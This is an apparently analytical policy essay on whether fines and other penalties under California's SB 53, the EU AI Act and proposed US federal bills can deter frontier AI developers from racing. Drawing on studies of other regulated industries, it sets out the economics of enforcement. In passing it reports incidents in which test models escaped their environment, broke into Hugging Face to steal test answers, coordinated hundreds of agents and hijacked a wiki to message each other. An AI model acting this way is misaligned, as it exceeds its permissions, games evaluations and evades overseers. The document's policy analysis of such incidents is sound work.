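Fines of $1 million per violation can add up, and SB 53's penalty clause doesn't define what counts as a single violation. An Attorney General could argue that each missing document, each affected model or each day of noncompliance is separate, and a judge would have to decide. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, so a company that never sent one could reasonably face four violations a year.

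To cancel out the $1.7 billion gain in the example, a court would have to find 1,700 violations and impose the maximum fine of $1 million for each, even if punishment were certain. If each day counted as one violation, the breach would have to last more than four and a half years.

New York's act gives a reason to doubt that judges would calculate penalties by the day. Its penalty for a missing disclosure statement is $1,000 per day, but its main penalty of $1 million or $3 million has no daily wording. A company's lawyers would argue that legislators would have included that wording in the main penalty if they had wanted it to apply daily.

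Several federal bills remove the doubt by specifying a daily amount. Under a daily fine, a developer can't pay once and keep breaking the law indefinitely. But a longer breach doesn't raise the fine relative to the gain, because each extra day adds both another fine and another day's gain. At a 50 per cent chance of a sanction, a maximum fine of $1 million a day is an expected penalty of $500,000 a day, against a daily gain of $23 million from selling the new model. For the expected penalty to exceed that gain, the regulator would need to prove about 47 violations at once.

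A daily fine also stops when the company complies, but the lead it gained by not complying may last. A developer that releases a model three weeks early, pays the fine for 21 days and then submits the missing paperwork keeps its new customers.

### Losing a market

The Commission can restrict a model's sale, which could cost a company more than a fine. Suppose Anthropic earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU. If it had to leave that market, it would lose about $37 million in revenue a day. Five days would cost more than the estimated maximum fine of $168 million for 2026, and 56 days would cost more than a fine of 3 per cent of its current annual revenue.

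An order against one model would cost less, because many customers could go back to the company's previous model. The company would lose only the difference in revenue between the two models. If the restricted model had raised European revenue by a quarter, the company would lose around $7 million in sales each day, and its losses would match the $168 million fine after about 23 days.

The value of a jurisdiction's market also limits what it can enforce alone. A company can leave Europe rather than comply, so it will accept a rule only if obeying costs less than losing its European customers (leaving aside any fines that the Commission can still collect for earlier breaches). A company might accept a six-month delay that applied only in Europe. But a six-month pause in training everywhere would slow its business in every country, and a developer that expected to lose its lead might leave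 Europe instead, even if that meant giving up a fifth of its sales.

The jurisdictions of California and the federal government are harder to leave. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, most of their senior staff and much of their property in the United States, so a federal order could reach the company as well as its product.

### The American proposals

Congress has considered much larger penalties than the states have adopted, and most of those it considered would accrue daily. The table compares them with Anthropic's revenue. The last column shows the fine for one violation lasting 21 days, during which the new model in the earlier example would earn about $485 million in profit.

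| Bill | Fine per day | Share of a day's revenue | Fine for 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure A.I. Development Act (July 2026) | At least $100,000 | 0.05% | $2.1 million |
| Schatz–Warner bill (September 2026) | Up to $250,000 per violation | 0.14% | $5.25 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | At least $1 million | 0.54% | $21 million |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026), ordinary duties | Up to $1 million per violation | 0.54% | $21 million |
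| FRONTIER Act, breach of an emergency order | Up to $10 million per violation | 5.4% | $210 million |

The 21-day period comes from the Secure A.I. Development Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) explains that a developer would have to give the National Security Agency a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, at least 21 days before putting it on the market. If a company skipped the wait and a court treated the breach as lasting 21 days, the minimum fine would be $2.1 million, less than half a per cent of the profit from releasing early.

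That figure is a minimum, however, and so is the $1 million a day in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as summarised in LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The day-care fine may have shown parents the worst that could happen, but a company facing a minimum penalty doesn't know how much more it could have to pay. A cautious company might obey for that reason, even if a court would rarely impose more than the minimum.

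Senators Brian Schatz and Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act in September. It would create an AI safety board in the Commerce Department and require developers to share new models with the government before releasing them. *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) describes how the two senators and their colleague Andy Kim tried to force a vote on the bill. The fine would be up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*), which Anthropic earns in about two minutes. But sharing a model with the government may also cost a company little, since the board could test the finished model while the company prepares its launch. If the board's standards required weeks of further work, $250,000 a day would be far too little to deter violations.

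The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have backed in the House, would do more to tighten the duties themselves. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, limiting developers' freedom to write weak ones. Large developers would need annual compliance audits, and the largest would also have to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. State attorneys general could enforce the act alongside the U.S. Attorney General, so a single reluctant official could not block every case. In exchange, the act would prevent states from adding their own duties on catastrophic risk and would displace the California, New York and Illinois laws.

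The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts a developer as large if, over three years, it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This would cover some start-ups below the states' $500 million threshold, but a laboratory that spent billions and sold nothing would still not face the audits.

The act's emergency orders could also apply to that laboratory. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend any frontier developer's training, sales or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable if the danger continued. On the same assumptions as before, a 45-day ban on sales would cost Anthropic about $1 billion in profit, about the same as the expected cost of a 50 per cent chance of a full 3 per cent fine.

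A penalty of $10 million a day would not be enough to stop the company from defying the order. It would gain $23 million a day from the model, so even if punishment were certain, the government would need to prove at least three violations for the penalties to exceed the gain. The more serious threat is that wilful violations would be crimes. An executive could authorise a profitable breach of SB 53 and leave the shareholders to pay the penalty, but here would have to consider criminal prosecution.

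Emergency orders, though, depend on whether a particular model poses an imminent danger, whether or not its developer has followed the rules and its own framework. They therefore do not punish racing, and an industry could move too fast for society to adapt without ever producing a model that meets the definition.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would make it harder for the government to stop a model. The threshold is a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, figures similar to those in the FRONTIER Act. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the risk must be imminent. According to Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), the main difference between the bills is that the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal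 court, which would owe no deference to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale.

The FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a model before justifying the order at a hearing, while Anthropic's draft would presumably let the developer keep selling during the case. If the case took 60 days, the new model in the example would earn about $1.4 billion in profit before any order took effect.

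A court could review an emergency order within days of its taking effect, which would give some protection without leaving a dangerous model on sale in the meantime. There is a reasonable argument for involving a judge, because an official who can stop a model without one might use the power against a company the administration dislikes. Hashim thinks Anthropic's experience of a "capricious executive branch" explains much of the draft. Arbitrary orders would also weaken deterrence, as mistaken fines do.

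The draft's evaluators could also be weak. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* notes that a developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not affect the evaluator's independence. The draft has no licensing requirement, and Hashim quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's warning that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. That would reduce the chance of detection. However, Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security and on the automation of AI research. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after the criticism.

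*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that combined a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care. A duty of care usually requires a company to take reasonable precautions even where no specific rule requires them. It would be harder to satisfy with paperwork than a duty to publish a framework, but a developer would also find it harder to know in advance whether it had done enough.

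Amodei's November 2026 outline goes further than Anthropic's October draft and is the only one of these proposals that directly addresses the pace of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor.

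That wait would cost a developer more than any other duty in these proposals, because it would slow research as well as sales. In the calculation based on Gan's model, a developer with a $1 trillion stake gained about $27 billion for each month by which it beat its rivals, or $5 billion if the danger was lower. If skipping the wait let it arrive two to three months sooner, it would gain roughly $54 billion to $81 billion, or $10 billion to $15 billion with the lower danger. A fine at the FRONTIER Act's highest daily rate would total $600 million to $900 million over the same period. No fine now before Congress could enforce such a wait by itself, so the work would have to be blocked before it began. The government would depend on evaluators inside the company to learn that a stronger model was about to be used.

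## How companies behave under penalties

No fine under an AI safety law had become public by early December 2026. California's SB 53 took effect only in January, and the European Commission has been able to fine AI providers only since August. The first disputes in both places are about whether the rules cover what a company did. Evidence of what companies do after a fine has to come from older industries, where researchers have followed companies through inspections, penalties and bad publicity.

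### The missing risk tiers

SB 53 lets each large developer write its own safety framework, then requires the developer to follow it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers risks from cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI promised to place every new model in one of three tiers for each risk, with different safeguards for each tier.

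In September, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, then the full GPT-5.6, then GPT-6 Astra, without publishing tiers for any of them. The company replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had tested GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra at the highest level for cyber risk. But according to Forlini, the Midas Project objected that the older framework doesn't assess loss of control, a danger that had just become prominent because models had escaped that summer.

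The alleged breach is easy to detect, since anyone can look for the tiers. OpenAI might still have had a reason not to assign one, because a high tier could commit it to safeguards that delay a release. But a company that had weighed that delay against a $1 million fine could have avoided both, because SB 53 would have let it delete the tiers from its framework and publish a justification. A disagreement about what the framework requires, or carelessness, is therefore at least as likely as a decision to pay the fine.

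The Midas Project had made a similar complaint in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated a high cyber risk. The group thought this rating should have triggered extra safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous". An Attorney General would have to prove in court that a company had breached such wording, so letting companies write their own rules lowers the chance of a sanction as well as the cost of complying.

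The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a consistent pattern in which companies seem to set aside commitments that conflict with a release. But the group looks for violations, so its list doesn't show how often companies kept a difficult promise.

### A hack that nobody had to report

In July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 AI agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack. Yet an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

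The reporting thresholds depend mainly on harm. Developers generally have 15 days to report unauthorised access or loss of control that leads to injuries or damage, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI would have faced no penalty under that duty for not reporting the Hugging Face incident, however large the maximum fine.

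OpenAI disclosed the hack anyway. This is weaker evidence of good faith than it seems, because KQED reported that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. Staying silent would have been risky because Hugging Face already had evidence of the hack.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

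By then OpenAI was already taking such measures. It said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A developer in that position gains if its rivals must face the same costs and delays. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the request could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors and still be necessary for safety. OpenAI had argued in 2025 that large companies could absorb compliance costs that young ones often could not.

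Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks California should have kept his earlier, tougher bill, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) treats SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws, but adds that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. By that standard, the law failed in the Hugging Face case because it didn't cover the incident, so the case is not evidence about whether a $1 million fine is enough.

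### The Commission's first cases

European regulators have stronger tools. The European Commission says it can request information, demand access to a model for evaluation, require a provider to reduce risks, impose fines, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and use the other powers if those are not enough.

So far it has moved slowly up that list. By September it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies (MLex, 2026). It then turned to OpenAI, over the Hugging Face hack, and Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during a test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that inquiry. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had supplied documents voluntarily,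 but the Commission's AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could begin that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By the time any case opens, about five months will have passed since the Hugging Face hack.

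A decision to fine a company could take much longer. Under the procedure in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a company can see the file and answer preliminary findings before the Commission fines it. These rights reduce mistakes but delay the penalty. The Commission has long experience in competition law, yet it opened its case on Google's shopping service in 2010 and did not impose the fine until 2017. AI companies would change greatly in seven years.

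A second OpenAI incident is a better test of what a developer does when nobody outside the company knows about a problem. In the spring, its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, using them to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers found the posts, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, weeks after its leaders had learned of it. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the AI Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay", but that the Commission would not say when it received OpenAI's report. It is also unclear whether an incident with no measurable harm counts as serious.

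According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The reporting duty already existed, but Tech Policy Press explains that the Commission gained the power to investigate and punish breaches only in August. OpenAI's silence in May is therefore evidence of how a company behaved under a legal duty that the Commission could not yet enforce. OpenAI reported the wiki incident after the Commission gained that power, but outsiders had already exposed it, so we can't credit the threat of a fine for the report.

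The AI Office's ability to detect violations will depend partly on how many staff it has. About 40 of its 140 employees work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

### The research exemption

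The largest legal uncertainty is whether the AI Act applies to unreleased models. Article 2(8), quoted in Apollo Research's analysis of internal AI use, exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters interprets this as exempting pre-market testing such as OpenAI's. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible for the incident was an internal research model.

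The Commission reads the law more broadly. It told Soares that a provider must manage systemic risks from the start of a large training run until the model is retired, and told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which a model arguably enters when it escapes. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the act, complained that deciding case by case was "not enough for legal certainty". He said the act would need updating if the exemption proved that broad.

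The narrow reading would have perverse effects in a race between developers. A developer that kept its strongest model private and used it to build a successor would escape the penalties, while one that released a weaker model would face them. Until a court settles the question, doubt about whether the law applies also lowers the expected penalty.

### What an inspection does

Outside AI, researchers can compare inspected companies with uninspected ones. California's workplace safety agency made this unusually easy by inspecting some employers in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) matched 409 inspected workplaces with 409 that had been eligible for a random inspection but did not receive one. Inspections cut the injury rate by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injuries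 by 26 per cent. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or companies' chances of survival.

The same three economists later found a similar effect nationally in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023). They studied a federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) programme that also assigned some inspections at random. On average, each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 per cent reduction. They estimated that OSHA could have prevented about twice as many by targeting its inspections better.

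Both studies measure the combined effect of an inspection and whatever followed it, including fines and orders to repair hazards. Haviland and colleagues (2012) tried to separate these effects in *A New Estimate of the Impact of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injury Rates*, using factories in Pennsylvania. After inspections that led to a penalty, injuries fell by 19 to 24 per cent a year for two years. Inspections without a penalty had no detectable effect. Factories were not penalized at random, so part of the drop may be a return to normal after unusually bad years. Still, the results suggest that an inspection alone was not enough to reduce injuries.

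The fines were small, with a maximum of $7,000 at the time for an ordinary serious violation. They could work because the repairs were often cheap too, and because a repeated or wilful violation could cost ten times as much. An AI developer that has forgotten to publish a document is in roughly the same position as these factories, but one that must postpone its best model for two months faces a much higher cost of complying.

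More inspection can also achieve very little. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the rate of inspections at randomly chosen industrial plants. Compliance at those plants rose only slightly. The regulator had already been visiting the worst polluters often, so the extra, randomly assigned inspections found fewer extreme violations. Because there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, a regulator would have less trouble deciding which to inspect, but it might find it harder to know what to look for.

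An earlier experiment in Gujarat is directly relevant to the auditors that AI companies have agreed to hire. Plants there chose and paid the private firms that measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report that these auditors routinely recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution.

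The second result matters most for a race. Plants behaved better once a false report was harder to buy, even though nobody raised the fines. Under the White House Accord, each AI company hires its own auditor, as the Gujarat plants did before the experiment. This creates the same conflict of interest, although reputation may keep a well-known audit firm more honest than a small local laboratory.

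### Fines, warnings and repeat offenders

Gray and Shimshack (2011) reviewed the research on pollution in *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement*. They concluded that inspections and sanctions substantially reduce later violations, both at the targeted plant and at others that learn of the enforcement. Some plants that already complied reduced their emissions further. Most of the studies covered large industrial plants in rich countries, whose emissions regulators can measure fairly well.

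In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one additional fine on an American pulp or paper mill reduced violations across the state's mills by about two-thirds in the following year. Almost all of this reduction came from the regulator's reputation, because mills that had not been fined became more careful after seeing another mill fined. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

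Judging by the paper mills, the first fine on an AI developer could matter more than its size suggests, and polite letters from a regulator would probably achieve little. But a mill that learned its regulator was serious could comply by operating its equipment properly, whereas an AI developer might have to give up a market to a rival.

The effect of a fine's size is harder to study, because regulators usually impose larger fines for worse offences. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) uses a statistical model of American factories to address this problem. The Environmental Protection Agency treats isolated violations of air pollution rules mildly, but it labels persistent offenders "high priority violators" and subjects them to closer scrutiny and much higher fines. If the agency ended this escalation but collected the same amount in fines, the damage from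 pollution would rise by an estimated 164 per cent. The agency would have to raise fines by an estimated 519 per cent to hold damage constant without escalation.

Escalating penalties work because a company that has paid a small fine for its factory's pollution still faces harsher penalties if it violates the rules again. New York and Illinois copy this approach by setting a higher maximum fine for later violations. But a factory's owner makes the same choice about pollution every month for decades. If an AI developer can gain a decisive lead from its first violation, the threat of harsher treatment for a second may not deter it.

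Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) pooled the results of dozens of studies in *What Works? A Systematic Review of Corporate Crime Deterrence*. Laws and punishments alone showed weak or inconsistent effects. Regulatory programmes that combined measures such as regular inspections, education and penalties worked better. The studies covered very different offences and many had weak designs, so they provide little evidence for any particular combination. The review agrees with the factory studies that a statute has little effect until somebody enforces it.

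### Publicity

A penalty can hurt a company through bad publicity as well as through the fine. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about workplaces whose penalties exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared cases just above the cutoff with almost identical ones just below it. After a press release, inspectors found 73 per cent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement.

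That is a very large effect for a press release, but it depended on managers reading local news about a business like their own and fearing that workers or customers would react. Frontier developers already get worldwide coverage. The Midas Project's allegations appeared in Fortune, but OpenAI's customers had no obvious reason to leave over a missing risk tier.

Investors' reactions follow the same logic. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, examined how share prices moved when British authorities announced penalties against financial companies. Companies that had cheated their customers or investors suffered reputational losses almost nine times as large as their fines, while those that had harmed other people suffered no such loss. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*,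 similarly found little or no reputational loss for polluters, whose market value fell by about as much as the legal penalties cost them.

This suggests that bad publicity will hurt an AI developer more for releasing a faulty product than for moving recklessly fast. When the victims have no dealings with the company, deterrence has to rely more on fines.

### Cartels and the price of being caught

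Companies in a cartel agree, usually in secret, to keep prices high, and the profits can be enormous. Economists have therefore tried to work out whether the penalties exceed the expected gain, a calculation legislators would also need to make for AI. Working only from cartels that had been caught, Bryant and Eckard (1991) estimated in *Price Fixing: The Probability of Getting Caught* that American authorities had at most a 13 to 17 per cent chance of catching a cartel in any given year.

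With odds like those, penalties would have to be several times the profits. In *Cartels as Rational Business Strategy: Crime Pays* (2012), Connor and Lande added up fines, damages and prison terms in the United States and concluded that the total was 9 to 21 per cent of what it should have been. In *Fines Against Hard Core Cartels in Europe* (2011), Combe and Monnier examined 64 cases and found that many fines were smaller than the estimated illegal profit, even before allowing for the cartels that escape.

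Allain, Boyer and colleagues (2015) disagreed in *Are Cartel Fines Optimal?* They pointed out that a company decides repeatedly whether to stay in a cartel, so it should weigh one more year's profit against the risk of being caught that year. By this standard, many recent European fines were large enough.

Suppose a cartel earns a company €10 million a year for six years, and the chance of being caught is 15 per cent a year. Dividing the whole €60 million profit by 15 per cent gives a deterrent fine of €400 million, while dividing one year's profit by 15 per cent gives about €67 million. The smaller fine suits a company that must break the law again every year to keep earning. But a developer that gained a lasting lead from one violation would collect all six years' benefits without breaking the rule again, and if its chance of a sanction was 15 per cent, the deterrent fine would be €400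 million.

Raising the chance of detection has worked against cartels. Under leniency programmes, the first cartel member to confess escapes punishment. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, studied the more generous programme that the United States introduced in 1993. Discoveries rose at first and later fell below their old level, as we would expect if authorities were catching more cartels and companies were forming fewer. A forbidden training run would also have many witnesses, since it needs engineers, chips and electricity. Rewarding the first insider to report one might deter companies more than a tenfold increase in the fine.

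Managers also fear some penalties more than fines. In a 2007 survey by Deloitte for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, companies ranked criminal penalties as the strongest deterrent to breaking competition law, followed by the disqualification of directors, bad publicity and then fines. These are opinions about hypothetical choices, and executives may dwell on the penalties that would fall on them personally, though that is also the argument for having such penalties.

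### Technology companies and privacy law

Privacy enforcement involves some of the same companies as the AI race, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also sets its fines by turnover. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 websites when the GDPR took effect in 2018. Within a week, the websites were using 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies. Regulators had not yet fined anyone, so the law and the fear of large fines had been enough to prompt the change. But the number of suppliers returned to its earlier level by the end of the year. The websites had also dropped small suppliers more readily than large ones, which increased market concentration and Google's relative share.

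A new law may change companies' behavior more at first than in the long run, especially if enforcement is slow to follow. AI laws are still in this early period.

Too few large companies have paid large privacy fines for a comparable statistical study of how they reacted. Three well-documented cases give some idea.

| Case | Fine | Time to earn it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, cookie banners (France, 2022) | €150 million | About 6 hours | A "reject all" button within months |
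| Meta, personalised advertising (Ireland, 2023) | €390 million | About 1.3 days | A new legal justification, then a request for consent |
| Facebook, privacy promises (United States, 2019) | $5 billion | About 33 days | New internal controls, then further allegations in 2023 |

The clearest change followed the smallest fine. France's privacy regulator, CNIL, fined Google because users could accept its tracking cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them. It also gave Google three months to make refusing as easy as accepting, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay. Google earned that much in about 14 seconds, but it still introduced a button for refusing cookies, first in France and then across Europe. The order named one change that anyone could check, and CNIL had already fined Google €100 million about a year before, so further fines were a credible threat. CNIL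 fined Google again in 2025 for other practices involving cookies and advertising.

Meta adjusted as little as it could. In a case that began with a complaint in 2018, the Irish regulator rejected Meta's claim that its contract with users allowed it to show them advertising based on their behaviour. Meta paid the fine, appealed, and continued the advertising under a different legal justification. It began asking for consent in November 2023, after the EU's highest court had ruled against its position and European regulators had decided to ban the practice. Users had to either agree or pay for a subscription, and the Commission fined Meta €200 million for this in 2025 under a different law.

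In that sequence, the court ruling and the ban seem to have had more effect than the fine, though each made the others more threatening. The American case was larger but no more decisive. Facebook had broken an earlier settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, and its share price rose when the press reported the size of the new settlement. Two of the five commissioners dissented, partly because the settlement did not change the company's business model. In 2023 the commission alleged that the company had also violated the new terms.

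### Companies racing for a market

A frontier AI developer might break a rule to get ahead of a rival and stay ahead. In most of these industries, companies break rules for other kinds of gain. A factory that neglects safety saves some money each year until it complies, and a cartel profits by preventing competition.

The pharmaceutical industry is a closer comparison, since patents give companies only a limited time to profit from each drug. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion, then a record for an American health fraud case, partly for promoting drugs for unapproved uses. The three best-known drugs in the case, Avandia, Paxil and Wellbutrin, had brought in roughly $28 billion during the years the settlement covered. Many of those sales were lawful, so the figures don't prove that the offence was profitable. But the company paid long after the sales, and the payment could not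 restore the market share that rival drugs had lost.

Ride-hailing in the 2010s resembled the AI race even more closely. Passengers wanted the service with the most drivers, drivers wanted the one with the most passengers, and investors funded losses in the hope of a lasting lead. Pollman and Barry (2017), in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, describe how companies such as Uber entered cities in defiance of the rules and tried to become too popular to ban. Pennsylvania's regulator fined Uber $11.4 million for almost 123,000 trips it arranged without permission in 2014. By the time Uber settled for $3.5 million in 2017, or about $28 a trip, the state had legalised the service.

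Those fines were a modest cost of entering the market for a company worth tens of billions of dollars. Uber behaved differently in France after police detained two of its executives in June 2015. It had kept UberPop, its service of unlicensed drivers, running despite a ban and had offered to pay the drivers' fines, but it suspended the service within days of the arrests. Violent protests by taxi drivers had also put pressure on the company, so the arrests may not have been the only reason, but years of smaller penalties had not stopped the service.
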